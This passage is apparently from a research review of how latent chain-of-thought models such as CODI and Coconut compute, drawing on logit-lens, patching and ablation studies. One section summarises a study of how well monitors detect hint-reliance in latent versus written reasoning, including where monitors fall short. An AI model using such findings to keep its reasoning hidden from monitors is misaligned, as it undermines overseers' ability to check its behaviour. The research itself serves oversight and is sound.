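
Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the search on 460 problems in which every number is different and is a single token. For Coconut on GPT-2, the search found a verified trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one test, 84% with two tests and 67% with three. The rates for that model's wrong answers were up to 62 points lower. CODI's rates differed by at most 8 points between base models. Across all models, Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe the success rate on correct answers as a majority in one place and "nearly a majority" in another, and the rate on wrong answers as a minority.

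A failed search could therefore be a warning that an answer is unreliable. The search would be less useful for finding out what went wrong, because it fails most often on the answers an overseer wants explained. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that models skip steps when they make mistakes. Alternatively, a model struggling with a problem may react less predictably when someone changes the numbers, which would make its steps fail the tests even if they were all present.

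The method also loses much of the speed that motivates latent reasoning. A three-step problem needs the original run plus at least nine altered runs if the steps don't share any. Shen and colleagues measured 0.27 seconds per run for CODI on Llama 1B, so ten runs in sequence would take 2.7 seconds, compared with 0.73 seconds for writing the reasoning out. Running the altered questions in parallel would reduce the delay but not the total computation. The method also requires a small set of known operators and results that are easy to tell apart, which rules out logic problems where every step is either true or false.

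### Monitoring for reliance on a hint

It may be enough for an overseer to detect that the model did something it shouldn't have, such as copying a suggested answer, without recovering the whole calculation. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (August 2026), Ferreira, Aziz and Titov tested how well monitors can detect such behavior in CODI and SIM-CoT, compared with a model that writes out its reasoning. All the models use Llama 3.2 1B Instruct.

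They ran each model on every question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". They counted a model as relying on the hint if its answer changed to match it. The monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to predict whether the model had relied on it. The hinted answer was always correct, because a wrong one would have made the task too easy, since the model would rarely give that answer without the hint.

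The released models were unsuitable as they were, because adding the correct answer to the question as a hint lowered CODI's accuracy on GSM8k from 55.5% to 30.7% and SIM-CoT's from 56.1% to 29.5%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all the models further on questions with hints, until CODI's accuracy with a hint reached 94.5% and SIM-CoT's reached 93.4%. Accuracy without hints barely changed. They saved several versions during this training, which relied on hints to different degrees.

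They then compared monitors that had access to different information. Some were language models fine-tuned to read the question and the model's answer. Depending on the version, these monitors also received the model's written reasoning, the top ten logit-lens tokens at each reading, or the text produced by SIM-CoT's step decoder. Others were probes, small classifiers trained on the model's activations at the answer.

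The score is the AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a random case of hint-reliance higher than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The monitors were trained on GSM8k and on ECQA, a set of everyday questions with explanations. They were then tested on unfamiliar data from SVAMP, which contains arithmetic problems, and SIQA, which contains questions about social situations. The GSM8k and ECQA columns below are calculated from the scores on unfamiliar data and the reported changes.

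| Model | What the monitor uses | GSM8k | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Direct answers | Activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Logit lens and answer | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
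| CODI | Activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Logit lens and answer | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Decoder text and answer | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that how well monitoring works depends more on the task and on access to the model's activations than on whether the reasoning is written or latent. On GSM8k, monitors of CODI and SIM-CoT that use the logit lens perform close to the monitor that reads written reasoning.

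Written arithmetic reveals hint-reliance because the calculation often contradicts the answer. For example, one model wrote 16/20×100=80 and then answered 60. Such mismatches occurred in 79% of cases with hint-reliance and 4% of those without. On ECQA the rates were 26% and 7%, since it is easy to write a plausible explanation for almost any option.

However, the monitors could achieve these high scores without following the reasoning. The hint is always correct, so a model counts as relying on it only if it would have got the question wrong alone. A monitor can predict this by judging how hard the question is. This may be why the monitor of the direct-answer model reached 0.87 on GSM8k, although that model has no reasoning to inspect. A better measure of what the logit lens adds is the improvement over a monitor that reads only the question and answer. For CODI, this improvement was 0.08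 on GSM8k, 0.02 on SVAMP, and slightly below zero on both sets of everyday questions.

SIM-CoT's additional supervision didn't make the model easier to monitor. On ECQA, its decoder produced nearly the same sentence about people and vacations for every latent token, whatever the question. On GSM8k, it produced well-formed equations that often repeated each other or had little to do with the problem. Probes that used only the latent tokens' activations detected hint-reliance on GSM8k better than monitors that read the lens output, so the tokens seem to contain signs of it that don't show up as words.

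The study covers one small base model and one type of hint, and the researchers had to train the models to rely on that hint. Latent tokens also contribute little on question-answering tasks, which could explain why they held so little readable information. Nothing in the training rewarded the models for hiding information from the monitor, as a penalty for detected behaviour might.

### Why a readable value may be unused

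The logit lens shows that a hidden state contains a value, but the model may not use the value from that state. The clearest case is the seventh reading, which comes from the last-layer state at the sixth latent token. CODI never feeds this state back, and no later position can attend to it. In the walking problem, the lens finds a 28 there, but deleting the state would not change the model's answer. The lower layers at that position could still pass on a 28, and the last-layer reading can't show whether they do.

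At the earlier readings, the last-layer state can affect later computation, because the projection turns it into the next latent token. For the number to contribute to the answer, the projection has to preserve it, and later positions have to attend to it and use it in the calculation. The number could also be a by-product of training the same weights to write out reasoning. A state that merely resembles those in written reasoning may produce an 8 through the lens, even if the model gets its answer from the question in another way.

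The opposite error is also possible, because a state can hold a value in a form that the output head can't decode. This may be true of the even-numbered positions, which appear meaningless. Failing to decode a value is therefore weak evidence that a step is missing.

The altered questions in the forward search don't resolve this. If the team in the running example starts with 4 members instead of 3, the 8 should become 9 and the 16 should become 18. This would happen whether the model doubled the stored 9 or worked out both numbers separately from the question. Telling the two cases apart requires changing the latent token while keeping the question the same.

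## Altering latent tokens to test what the answer depends on

Activation patching changes a latent token without changing the question. An experimenter runs the model on one problem, the donor, and saves the vector at one position. The experimenter then runs the model on a second problem, replaces the vector at the same position with the saved one, and lets the model compute the rest as usual. If the answer changes, it depended on something in the original vector.

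A changed answer is weak evidence of what a latent vector holds, because any foreign vector might disrupt the calculation. In the running example, the third latent vector seems to hold the 8 from 3+5. A team that starts with 6 members and recruits 2 also gives an 8, and a team that starts with 4 and recruits 5 gives a 9. If the vector carries the 8, replacing it with one from the first team should leave the answer unchanged, and replacing it with one from the second should change the answer to the number obtained by using 9 instead of 8. A random vector may change the answer too, but it shouldn't produce that number more often than chance.

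Within this template, any donor problem with both the 8 and the 16 also has the answer 24, so a patch that doesn't change the answer could mean that the vector carries the 24. Donors from other templates, where the same two values lead to a different answer, avoid this ambiguity.

### Replacing the 8 and the 16

Cywinski and colleagues tried all three kinds of replacement on their three-mode Llama model. They filled each of their 20 templates with ten sets of numbers and overwrote one latent vector at a time. They used averages over several other problems instead of single donors, which reduces the effect of features specific to any one problem.

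The logit lens shows the 8 and the 16 at the third and fifth latent vectors. Replacing these vectors with averages from problems with the same intermediate values left accuracy unchanged, while averages from problems with different values lowered it notably. At the other positions, neither kind of average affected accuracy, so the answer doesn't seem to need anything specific to the problem from those vectors. Even random vectors didn't lower accuracy at the last two positions. These are presumably the sixth and seventh, since Cywinski and colleagues count seven vectors. Only the result for the sixth is informative, because CODI never feeds the seventh back.

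An average over problems with many different values may not represent any specific number, so it could have lowered accuracy by removing the 8 without supplying a wrong value. A second experiment therefore averages the fifth vector separately for each value of the second result. If the replacement represents 20 instead of 16, the answer in the running example should change from 24 to 8+20=28.

Without patching, the model almost never gave the predicted new answer. With patching, it did so significantly more often, whether the average came from the same template or from others, and more often than with a random vector. The patch therefore steered the calculation rather than just disrupting it. The predicted answer was still not very frequent, but Cywinski and colleagues point out that they changed only one vector, while the question itself still led to the original answer.

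The low frequency could have other causes. The third vector still held the 8, so the model could have recomputed 16 at a later position. It could also have multiplied 8 by 3 directly, without using the 16.

This experiment shows that the answer sometimes depends on the stored 16, but not that the stored 8 produced the 16. Replacing the third vector lowered accuracy, but that would also happen if the model took 16 straight from the question and used the 8 only in the final sum. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* studies this dependence between intermediate results using polynomial problems.

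### Are the latent tokens enough?

Patching can also repair a run that would otherwise fail. Cywinski and colleagues made 50 versions of each question with different numbers and averaged the model's activations over them. The averaged activations keep the story about the team but no longer specify 3, 5 and 2, and the model almost never answered correctly from them. They then inserted latent vectors from elsewhere.

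| Latent vectors inserted | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Originals from the same problem | Partial recovery |
| Averages from other problems with the same intermediate values | About the same recovery |
| Averages from other problems with different intermediate values | No recovery |

Cywinski and colleagues describe the recovery as "about 20% accuracy (from a baseline of 55%)". This probably means that accuracy rose from almost zero to about 20%, compared with 55% in an ordinary run. It could also mean that the model recovered a fifth of the 55%, or 11%. Either way, the latent tokens were not enough for most of the problems that the model can normally solve. The match between the first two rows is more useful, because it suggests that the intermediate values account for nearly everything the latent tokens contributed.

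The recovery may understate that contribution. In the running example, the last step, 8+16, uses only intermediate results. If some of the other templates end with a step that needs a number from the question, averaging removed that number too, and the model could not have reached the answer even with perfect latent tokens.

The model also does part of the computation before its first latent token. Cywinski and colleagues found signs of both intermediate results and the final answer in its activations on the question. This gives the model a second source for the same values, which would help explain why replacing a single vector often failed to change the answer.

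Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, compared the two sources in GPT-2 models trained with CODI and Coconut. They ran each model on a problem (the clean run) and on a partner problem with a different answer (the corrupted run). In a third run they gave the model the partner problem but inserted activations from the clean run at chosen positions. The score for an insertion is

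$$\mathrm{IE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}})}{\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{corrupted}})},$$

where each $P$ is the model's distribution over answer tokens and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. If the corrupted run has a divergence of 2.0 from the clean one and the insertion reduces it to 0.5, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means full recovery, and a negative score means that the insertion made things worse.

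On arithmetic, inserting a single latent position recovered little. Inserting all the latent positions recovered more than any other set of positions for both CODI and Coconut, even though the model was reading a different problem's question. With CODI, the question's positions also scored very high. On ProsQA, the latent positions recovered nothing, and the recovery came from the question's positions.

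The two experiments measured different things, so the strong joint effect is not directly comparable with the 20% above, though it looks more favourable to the latent tokens. Aswal and colleagues scored the distance between distributions, which can shrink a lot without making the top answer correct. Their partner problems also contained actual numbers, whereas an averaged question is unlike any input the model has seen.

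### Storing and computing at alternate positions

In *Scratchpad Thinking*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used patching to explain why readable and unreadable latent tokens alternate. They propose that in CODI on GPT-2, odd-numbered steps carry out an operation and even-numbered steps store the numbers involved.

Part of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Interfering with the features for numbers hurt performance most at the storage steps. In another test, the model was forced to answer early, and its accuracy jumped after computation steps.

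A difference in counting may explain the apparent conflict with Cywinski and colleagues, who found the stored values in the odd-numbered third and fifth vectors. The lens reveals the 8 in the last-layer state at the second latent token, and CODI feeds this state back as the third latent token. If the start marker is step one, the second latent token is step three and the third is step four. The model would then compute the 8 at an odd step and store it at the next even step. Overwriting the third latent vector changes the input to step four, where Goyal and colleagues would expect the most damage. Likewise, the model would compute the 16 at step five and store it at step six.

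The agreement between GPT-2 and Llama is encouraging because the two groups worked separately. But the alternation may have little to do with CODI's training. Aswal and colleagues applied the logit lens to several GPT-2 models that lack parts of the method. They found a similar alternation in Coconut and even in a model trained only to write out its reasoning, without latent tokens. The pattern varied in strength and in the steps where it peaked. A model with learned pause tokens, which have no feedback loop, showed intermediate results more often overall than CODI did.

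In every model, the match between the $t$-th latent position and the $t$-th written step also fell sharply at later steps. This is evidence against a scratchpad that follows the trace one step per token, but it doesn't rule out the two-part cycle, in which the second result would appear two positions after the first.

These controls test what the lens shows but don't repeat the interventions, so the pause-token model may display an 8 that it never uses, while CODI uses its own. Running the same patches on both models would test this.

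### Removing latent tokens singly and together

Patching with chosen values requires templates, which limits it to a narrow set of problems. To test ordinary benchmark questions, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, instead replaced one latent step at a time with a vector of zeros. They then let the later steps run and measured the flip rate, the share of questions whose final answer changed. They did this for CODI and Coconut, with GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as base models.

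On GSM8K, several models changed their answers on 10–20% of questions or more. On CommonsenseQA, this flip rate mostly stayed below 10%. Some steps mattered more than others, and in several cases the flip rate peaked in the middle of the sequence. Coconut generally had higher flip rates than CODI on the same base model, and stronger base models had lower rates.

A flip is any change of answer, including from wrong to right, so these rates don't measure lost accuracy. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern across steps in CODI on Llama with other replacements, such as average vectors and added noise. But none of their replacements came from a problem with a known intermediate value, so a high flip rate could mean that a step holds the 16, or that an abnormal vector there disrupts the model.

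The latent tokens may matter together even if altering a single step rarely flips the answer. Aswal and colleagues removed all of the tokens at once from their GPT-2 models.

| Model | GSM8k, with latent tokens | GSM8k, without | ProsQA, with latent tokens | ProsQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Pause tokens, no feedback | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
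| Coconut with mixed training stages | 30.8% | 39.1% | 96.0% | 91.8% |

CODI lost 16 points on arithmetic and Coconut lost 28, consistent with Coconut's higher flip rates. Neither model needed latent tokens on ProsQA, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how the experimenter removes the information. CODI on GPT-2 lost 31.5 points when Dilgren and Wiegreffe averaged its latent tokens, about twice what it lost when another group left them out. The two groups used different checkpoints, but some of the gap probably comes from the interference that averages cause.

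The version of Coconut in the last row of the table sometimes trained on stages other than the scheduled one. Its accuracy rose to 39.1% when the latent tokens were removed, close to the 41.9% scored by the model trained only on written reasoning. It had probably learned from the early stages to write out its reasoning whenever latent tokens were absent. Tests that remove latent tokens should therefore cover what the model writes as well as whether its answer is correct.

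Aswal and colleagues also tested whether the answer depends on particular directions within a latent vector. At each position, they found the directions in which a small change most affected the loss. Deleting those directions lowered accuracy on arithmetic, while deleting the same number of random directions had no effect. They also amplified the directions by factors of up to 100. This changed many answers, but amplifying random directions changed about as many, so the amplification result is not evidence that the chosen directions control the model's reasoning.

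### How influence passes between steps

To trace where a disturbance goes, Li and colleagues zeroed step $t$ and then read the model's prediction at a later step $s$, as if the reasoning had ended there. The influence of one step on the other is the average change in the probabilities for the correct answer's tokens:

$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(s)}_{\text{normal}} \,\big\|\, p^{(s)}_{\text{step } t \text{ zeroed}}\big)\Big], \qquad t < s.$$

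They summarised the results by locality, the share of all influence that passes between neighbouring steps. Six steps form 15 ordered pairs, of which 5 are neighbours, so evenly spread influence would give a locality of 0.33.

Models that write out their reasoning had a locality of at least 0.6 on GSM8K with all three base models, which is close to a chain in which each step mainly affects the next. CODI and Coconut were markedly less local, as influence often skipped steps and more of it went to the last two. Coconut's strongest links often ran from an early step directly to the final one. CODI had fewer of these shortcuts, but its pattern varied more between base models.

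Li and colleagues take this as evidence that latent reasoning doesn't proceed as a chain. But if CODI stores results at every other position, a sequential calculation would skip positions too. The 8 in the third latent vector would influence the 16 in the fifth, and the measure would count this as non-local. Skips of two positions are therefore compatible with a step-by-step calculation, but Coconut's long jumps to the end are harder to reconcile with one.

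The measure also tracks the answer, not the intermediate results. If zeroing the third vector changes the prediction at the sixth step, the cause may be a missing 16 or simply a missing 8 in the final sum. The comparison with written reasoning is uneven too, because Li and colleagues altered the single vector that makes up a latent step but only the state at the last of a written step's several tokens.

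They also cut the reasoning short and recorded the earliest step at which each model gave the correct answer. On CommonsenseQA, most solvable questions were solved within a few steps, while on GSM8K the total number solved often kept rising until the sixth step. This total can't fall, because a question still counts as solved if the model later switches to a wrong answer. The late gains on GSM8K could therefore include some lucky intermediate guesses.

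The last experiment used yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA on which a model gave both answers when sampled repeatedly. The model's output favoured one answer from the first steps, but a separate reading of the latent states gave both answers considerable probability until the final step. Li and colleagues conclude that the latent states keep both answers open after the output favours one. But their score is the smaller of the two answers' probabilities, so it is also high when the reading recovers no information about either answer. Patching a state from a "yes" run into a "no" run would show whether the alternative can still affect the outcome.

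### A protocol for the running example

The most informative experiment on CODI would change the 8 and see what else changes as a result. It should use problems that the model answers correctly without patching, and donors that each represent one definite value. The model could reach 24 in at least four ways, which three interventions together can distinguish.

| How the model reaches 24 | 8 becomes 9, later tokens recomputed | 8 becomes 9, fifth vector held at 16 | 16 becomes 18, third vector left at 8 |
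|---|---|---|---|
| The stored 8 produces 16, then 8+16 | 27 | 25 | 26 |
| 8 and 16 come separately from the question, then 8+16 | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| The stored 8 times 3 | 27 | 27 | 24 |
| Directly from the question | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Cywinski and colleagues ran the equivalent of the test in the last column, which can't distinguish between the first two rows. A model may also solve different problems in different ways, so the result to report is the share of problems that fit each row and the share that fit none.

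Each of the following controls rules out a particular mistake.

| Control | Mistaken conclusion without it |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent tokens before patching any | A patch did no harm because the replacement carried the right value, when the model ignores its latent tokens on this task |
| Same-value donor with other operands and another final answer | The vector stores a number, when any foreign vector would have caused the damage, or when it stores the final answer |
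| Different-value donor with a predicted new answer | The value transferred successfully, when nothing at that position affects the answer |
| Random vector of the same length | The patch steered the model, when it only disrupted it |
| Patch all latent tokens together as well as singly | The latent tokens hardly matter, when each one has a backup elsewhere |
| Recompute later tokens in one run and hold them fixed in another | Each result produces the next, when the model stores them side by side |
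| The same patches on a model without CODI's matching loss or feedback | Distillation created the pattern, when ordinary training on written reasoning also produces it |

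## Longer chains of dependent steps

Most GSM8k problems take only a few steps, and a model can often find an intermediate result without using the previous one. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan) avoids both limits with an artificial task in which each step depends on the one before, the chain can be any length, and the experimenter knows every intermediate result.

### The task

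The input is a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_{n+1}$, each between 1 and $m-1$. The state starts at $s_1 = x_1$, and every later number updates it:

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod m.$$

The notation "mod $m$" means keeping only the remainder after division by $m$, which is 50 by default. For the inputs 12, 7 and 4,

$$s_2 = 12\times 7+1 = 85 \to 35, \qquad s_3 = 35\times 4+1 = 141 \to 41.$$

This two-step problem has one intermediate result, 35, and its answer is 41. Every state is one token, so matching at one position can cover the whole answer.

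The task comes from *Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024), which used it with $m=11$ to study written reasoning. When the model writes down each state, two layers are enough even for long chains. The first layer finds where the input ends, and the second uses that position to fetch the next number and update the state.

Liang and Pan used CODI to train a GPT-2-style transformer with three layers, two attention heads per layer and six latent tokens. To train a model for $n$-step problems, they used 2,500 examples of each list length up to $n+1$. They matched activations at a marker just before the answer, where the teacher's context includes every state except the last.

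### Two steps and two routes

In two-step problems, the 35 is readable at all six latent tokens. The logit lens gives it an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, depending on the position. Linear probes identify it almost perfectly at the latent tokens, compared with 2% for guessing, and already detect it at the start marker after the second layer.

The model handles the final input, 4, differently. Probes can't recover it from the latent tokens, but they recover it almost perfectly at the end marker and about 85% of the time at the answer marker. Several attention heads at the answer marker also attend directly to the 4 in the question. The model seems to combine the stored 35 with the 4 only when it answers.

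Liang and Pan tested this by blocking attention. When the answer marker could attend to the question but not to the latent tokens or the two markers around them, accuracy on problems the model had previously answered correctly fell from 100% to 3.8%. They then unblocked one position at a time. In a separate test, they replaced the activations at one position with those from a problem that had the same final input but a different middle state.

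| Position | Accuracy if only this position is unblocked | Answer changes after replacement | Answer becomes the donor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 4.9% | 98.7% | 90.1% |
| Latent token 1 | 87% | 97.5% | 80.1% |
| Latent token 2 | 97% | 91.0% | 71.5% |
| Latent token 3 | 94% | about half | not given |
| Latent token 4 | 80% | not given | not given |
| Latent token 5 | 47% | not given | 0.5% |
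| Latent token 6 | 28% | not given | 0% |
| End marker | 4% | not given | 0% |

Any of the first four latent tokens can supply the value 35 on its own, but replacing that value reliably changes the answer only near the start. This is probably because the model keeps several copies. A change at the first latent token spreads to the later ones, while a change at the fifth leaves four correct copies in place.

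The start marker shows the opposite pattern. The model computes the 35 there, but only after the second of its three layers, which is probably too late for the answer marker to read and use it. Feeding the state back as the first latent token makes the 35 available from the bottom layer. So in two-step problems the latent tokens mostly carry forward a result the model found on its first pass over the question. They did the same with the 24 in CODI's walking problem.

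The replacement test alone can't show that the position holds the middle state, because replacing it would have the same effect if it held the donor's final answer. Activation patching rules out that possibility. Liang and Pan doubled one input, which usually led to a wrong answer, and then restored activations from the correct run. When they doubled the last input, restoring the latent tokens recovered nothing, although it would have recovered the correct answer if those tokens stored it. Restoring the answer marker after the second layer recovered everything. When they doubled the middle input, restoring the start marker after the second layer recovered everything, while restoring the first latent token recovered about 80%, the second about 70%, and later ones nothing.

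### Three steps, then four

Adding a fourth input, 6, gives a three-step problem with the answer $41\times 6+1=247\to 47$. The intermediate results are now 35 and 41. The 35 is readable early in the latent tokens, and the 41 is clearest at the end marker.

The patching results are consistent with the model calculating in the same order. If one of the first two inputs is wrong, restoring the early latent tokens repairs much of the damage. An error in the third input is best repaired at the end marker, and an error in the fourth at the answer marker. The model therefore seems to store 35, combine it with the 4 to get 41 at the end marker, and combine that with the 6 when it answers.

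This is the best evidence so far that CODI can learn a causal sequence, in which one intermediate result produces the next. A more direct test would replace the stored 35 and check whether the 41 changes too, but Liang and Pan report such replacements only for two-step problems. Most of the seeds and small architectures they tried showed both results, but some showed only the second.

With four or more steps, the full sequence of intermediate results is no longer readable. In models trained for 4, 5, 7, 9 and 31 steps, usually only the last one is readable, though sometimes the last two are, in the right order. In one five-step model, $s_4$ appears in the early latent tokens and $s_5$ towards the end. The final input still goes directly to the answer marker.

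A shortage of latent tokens can't explain why this happens at four steps, since a four-step problem has three intermediate results and the model has six latent tokens. But the missing results don't prove that the model skipped the calculation either. It could merge updates before applying them. Multiplying by 7 and adding 1, then multiplying by 4 and adding 1, is the same as

$$4(7s+1)+1 = 28s+5.$$

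With $s=12$ this gives $341\to 41$, without producing the 35. The probes test for exact states, so they would miss this kind of calculation.

### Why some history can be dropped

Liang and Pan argue that the model can ignore early states because the task itself often erases them. Suppose the next input is 10 and $m=50$. The states 20 and 35 lead to

$$20\times 10+1 = 201\to 1, \qquad 35\times 10+1=351\to 1.$$

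The result of multiplying by 10 depends only on the state's remainder modulo 5, which is 0 for both states. Ten different states lead to each possible result, so later steps can't depend on which of the ten came before. With the prime modulus 41, the same two states lead to 37 and 23, and no later update can remove the difference.

The theorem covers every multiplier $x$. Let $d$ be the greatest common divisor of $x$ and $m$. If $d=1$, the update is reversible, so different states lead to different results. Otherwise, the update merges the states in groups of $d$, leaving $m/d$ possible results. When $m$ is prime, every multiplier from 1 to $m-1$ has $d=1$, so all of these updates are reversible.

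For $m=50$, 20 of the 49 possible multipliers are reversible, so the probability that the last $k$ updates are all reversible is $(20/49)^k$. On average, a chain ends with only 0.7 consecutive reversible updates. Liang and Pan conclude that the answer usually depends on the last few updates and a compressed summary of the earlier history. A model with a limited budget can therefore do fairly well by tracking only late states.

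But an update that merges states may still leave many of them distinct. Multiplying by 2, for example, maps the 50 states to 25. Several updates multiply an earlier state by the product of their inputs, so that state has no effect on the result only when the product is a multiple of $m$. With random inputs and $m=50$, this takes 10.4 updates on average, so the model can't always get the right answer by starting from the last two or three inputs.

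### Accuracy with prime and composite moduli

Liang and Pan compared CODI with a model that answers directly and a model that writes out its states, on lists of up to 32 numbers and with every modulus from 41 to 50. The second column of the table below follows from the rule about products, and the accuracies are averages over all list lengths.

| Modulus | Average updates until an earlier state stops mattering | Direct | CODI | Written |
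|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6.0 | 45.6% | 91.1% | 100% |
| 45 | 7.8 | 39.9% | 67.1% | 100% |
| 42 | 9.1 | 35.7% | 66.4% | 100% |
| 50 | 10.4 | 25.8% | 44.0% | 100% |
| 44 | 14.8 | 18.4% | 34.2% | 97.3% |
| 49 | 16.0 | 8.5% | 20.0% | 100% |
| 46 | 45.1 | 5.9% | 16.7% | 93.6% |
| 41 (prime) | never | 5.4% | 8.7% | 100% |
| 43 (prime) | never | 5.3% | 8.6% | 28.7% |
| 47 (prime) | never | 2.1% | 8.3% | 90.9% |

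The scores fall gradually, although Liang and Pan describe a sharp split between prime and composite moduli. The scores for the composites 46 and 49 are closer to those for the primes than to the score for 48. Ranking all the composites by how long it takes to erase an earlier state correctly predicts the order of CODI's scores, which supports the compressibility account better than the split does.

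It also explains why 46 is so hard. About half of its multipliers merge states, roughly as many as for 45, but nearly all of them merge states only in pairs. Only 23 can remove the rest of the history.

The direct-answer model's scores follow the same order, so compressibility seems to determine how hard the task is for any model that must answer after a fixed amount of computation, not only for CODI. Latent tokens raise scores at every modulus, by 45 points at modulus 48 but only 3 at modulus 41.

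For the primes, CODI may have learned just one update. Suppose a model solved lists of one or two numbers and guessed on the other 30 lengths. If every length counts equally, its accuracy with $m=41$ would be

$$\frac{2}{32}+\frac{30}{32}\times\frac{1}{41} = 8.5\%,$$

very close to CODI's 8.7%. A model that could only repeat a single number would get 5.5%, compared with 5.4% for the direct-answer model. By this estimate, six latent tokens gained CODI a single step. The hidden states fit this picture. With $m=41$, the last intermediate result is no longer readable in the latent tokens of long chains, and even two-step problems show no reliable middle state.

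The written-reasoning model did badly at 43 but well at 41 and 47. All three are prime, so compressibility can't explain the difference, and training must sometimes fail for other reasons. The individual scores probably come from single runs, and small differences between them mean little.

### Function composition

To check that the result doesn't depend on modular arithmetic, Liang and Pan replaced the multiplications with lookup tables. Each problem consists of a starting state from 0 to 49 and a list of operations from a fixed set of eight. Each operation is a table that maps every state to another. Some tables are reversible, and others map several states to the same result. This format can represent any process with a finite number of states and deterministic operations, including the original task.

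The theorem carries over if $m/d$ is replaced by the number of distinct results an operation can produce. A sequence of operations can't keep more states distinct than the operation in it with the fewest possible results, and a sequence of reversible operations keeps all states distinct.

| Steps | All operations merge states | Some do | All reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | Full sequence readable | Full sequence readable | Full sequence readable |
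| 5 | Full sequence readable | Late results only | No reliable sequence |
| 7 and 9 | Last result only | Last result only | Last result not readable |

As the theory predicts, the last intermediate result in a long chain stays readable if the chain loses information and disappears otherwise.

The five-step row is harder to reconcile with the theory. The set of operations that merges states most often makes early history least necessary, yet the model keeps the whole sequence with this set. Liang and Pan attribute this to difficulty, arguing that a model computes every step if it has the capacity, falls back on late states if the task allows that, and otherwise fails. This is plausible, but it means compressibility alone can't predict whether a model will compute every step or only the last ones. They also built the set of operations only once for each experiment, so some differences could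 come from the particular tables.

CODI handled four reversible lookup operations but failed on two multiplications modulo 41, so reversible updates alone don't cause failure on short chains either. One likely reason for the difference is that the lookup task has only 400 entries to learn (eight tables of 50 states), whereas multiplication modulo 41 has 1,640 combinations of state and multiplier. Some of the difficulty with prime moduli may therefore come from learning the update rule rather than remembering the history.

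### More latent tokens and different losses

Liang and Pan varied the number of latent tokens from 1 to 20 on 31-step problems with $m=50$, but extra tokens didn't reliably produce a longer sequence of readable states. Using two to seven layers or up to eight attention heads didn't reliably do so either.

Twenty latent tokens in a three-layer model provide about 60 more layers of sequential computation, or nearly two for each step, so a shortage of layers doesn't fully explain why the early results are missing. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) proves that latent reasoning can work with a number of iterations proportional to the length of the calculation's longest chain of dependent operations. Here that chain could be short, because merging neighbouring updates in pairs reduces 31 updates to one in five rounds. These results show what a suitable model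 could compute, but CODI's training evidently doesn't find such solutions.

In ablations on the same 31-step problems, removing the matching loss left the late intermediate results readable in the latent tokens, but removing the teacher loss as well made them unreadable. So in these models, the readable results come mainly from training the shared weights to write out the states, and matching activations before the answer isn't needed to produce them. Matching may still improve accuracy, as it did on GSM8k.

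Liang and Pan didn't test stepwise targets, and the closest evidence comes from other architectures. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reasons while it reads the question. After each short chunk of text, a small decoder writes a thought, such as the current value of a variable. The model compresses the thought into vectors and adds them to the next chunk. Each thought has a text target, and training supplies the correct earlier thoughts, so the learning signal doesn't have to travel back through the whole chain.

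One of their tasks tracks a coin through a series of flips. Each flip is reversible, so the result always depends on the early flips. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on sequences of up to 40 operations and tested it on 40 to 100. With compressed thoughts it scored 100%, compared with 64.4% for written reasoning. On a harder task with several interacting variables, it scored 97.7%, compared with 87.8%. So a model can learn reversible chains with compressed thoughts, at least when there are only two states. But this method both provides a target for every step and uses more thoughts for longer inputs, so the results don't show which one CODI lacks. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) also supervises each latent step, in a model that repeats its layers instead of adding tokens. The paper's interventions suggest that the state behaves like a single program moving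 forward.

A useful experiment would train two versions of CODI on chains with $m=47$, both with one latent token per step, but only one with the correct state as a target for each token. If only that version succeeded, the missing targets would explain the failure. If both succeeded, the fixed number of latent tokens would be the more likely cause.

### From three layers to larger models

The three-layer results probably don't give a usable limit for larger models. GPT-2 Small has four times as many layers, and a pretrained model can already do some arithmetic, so it doesn't have to learn the update rule from a few thousand examples. Liang and Pan say that the point where the full sequence stops working depends on the task, the model and the amount of training.

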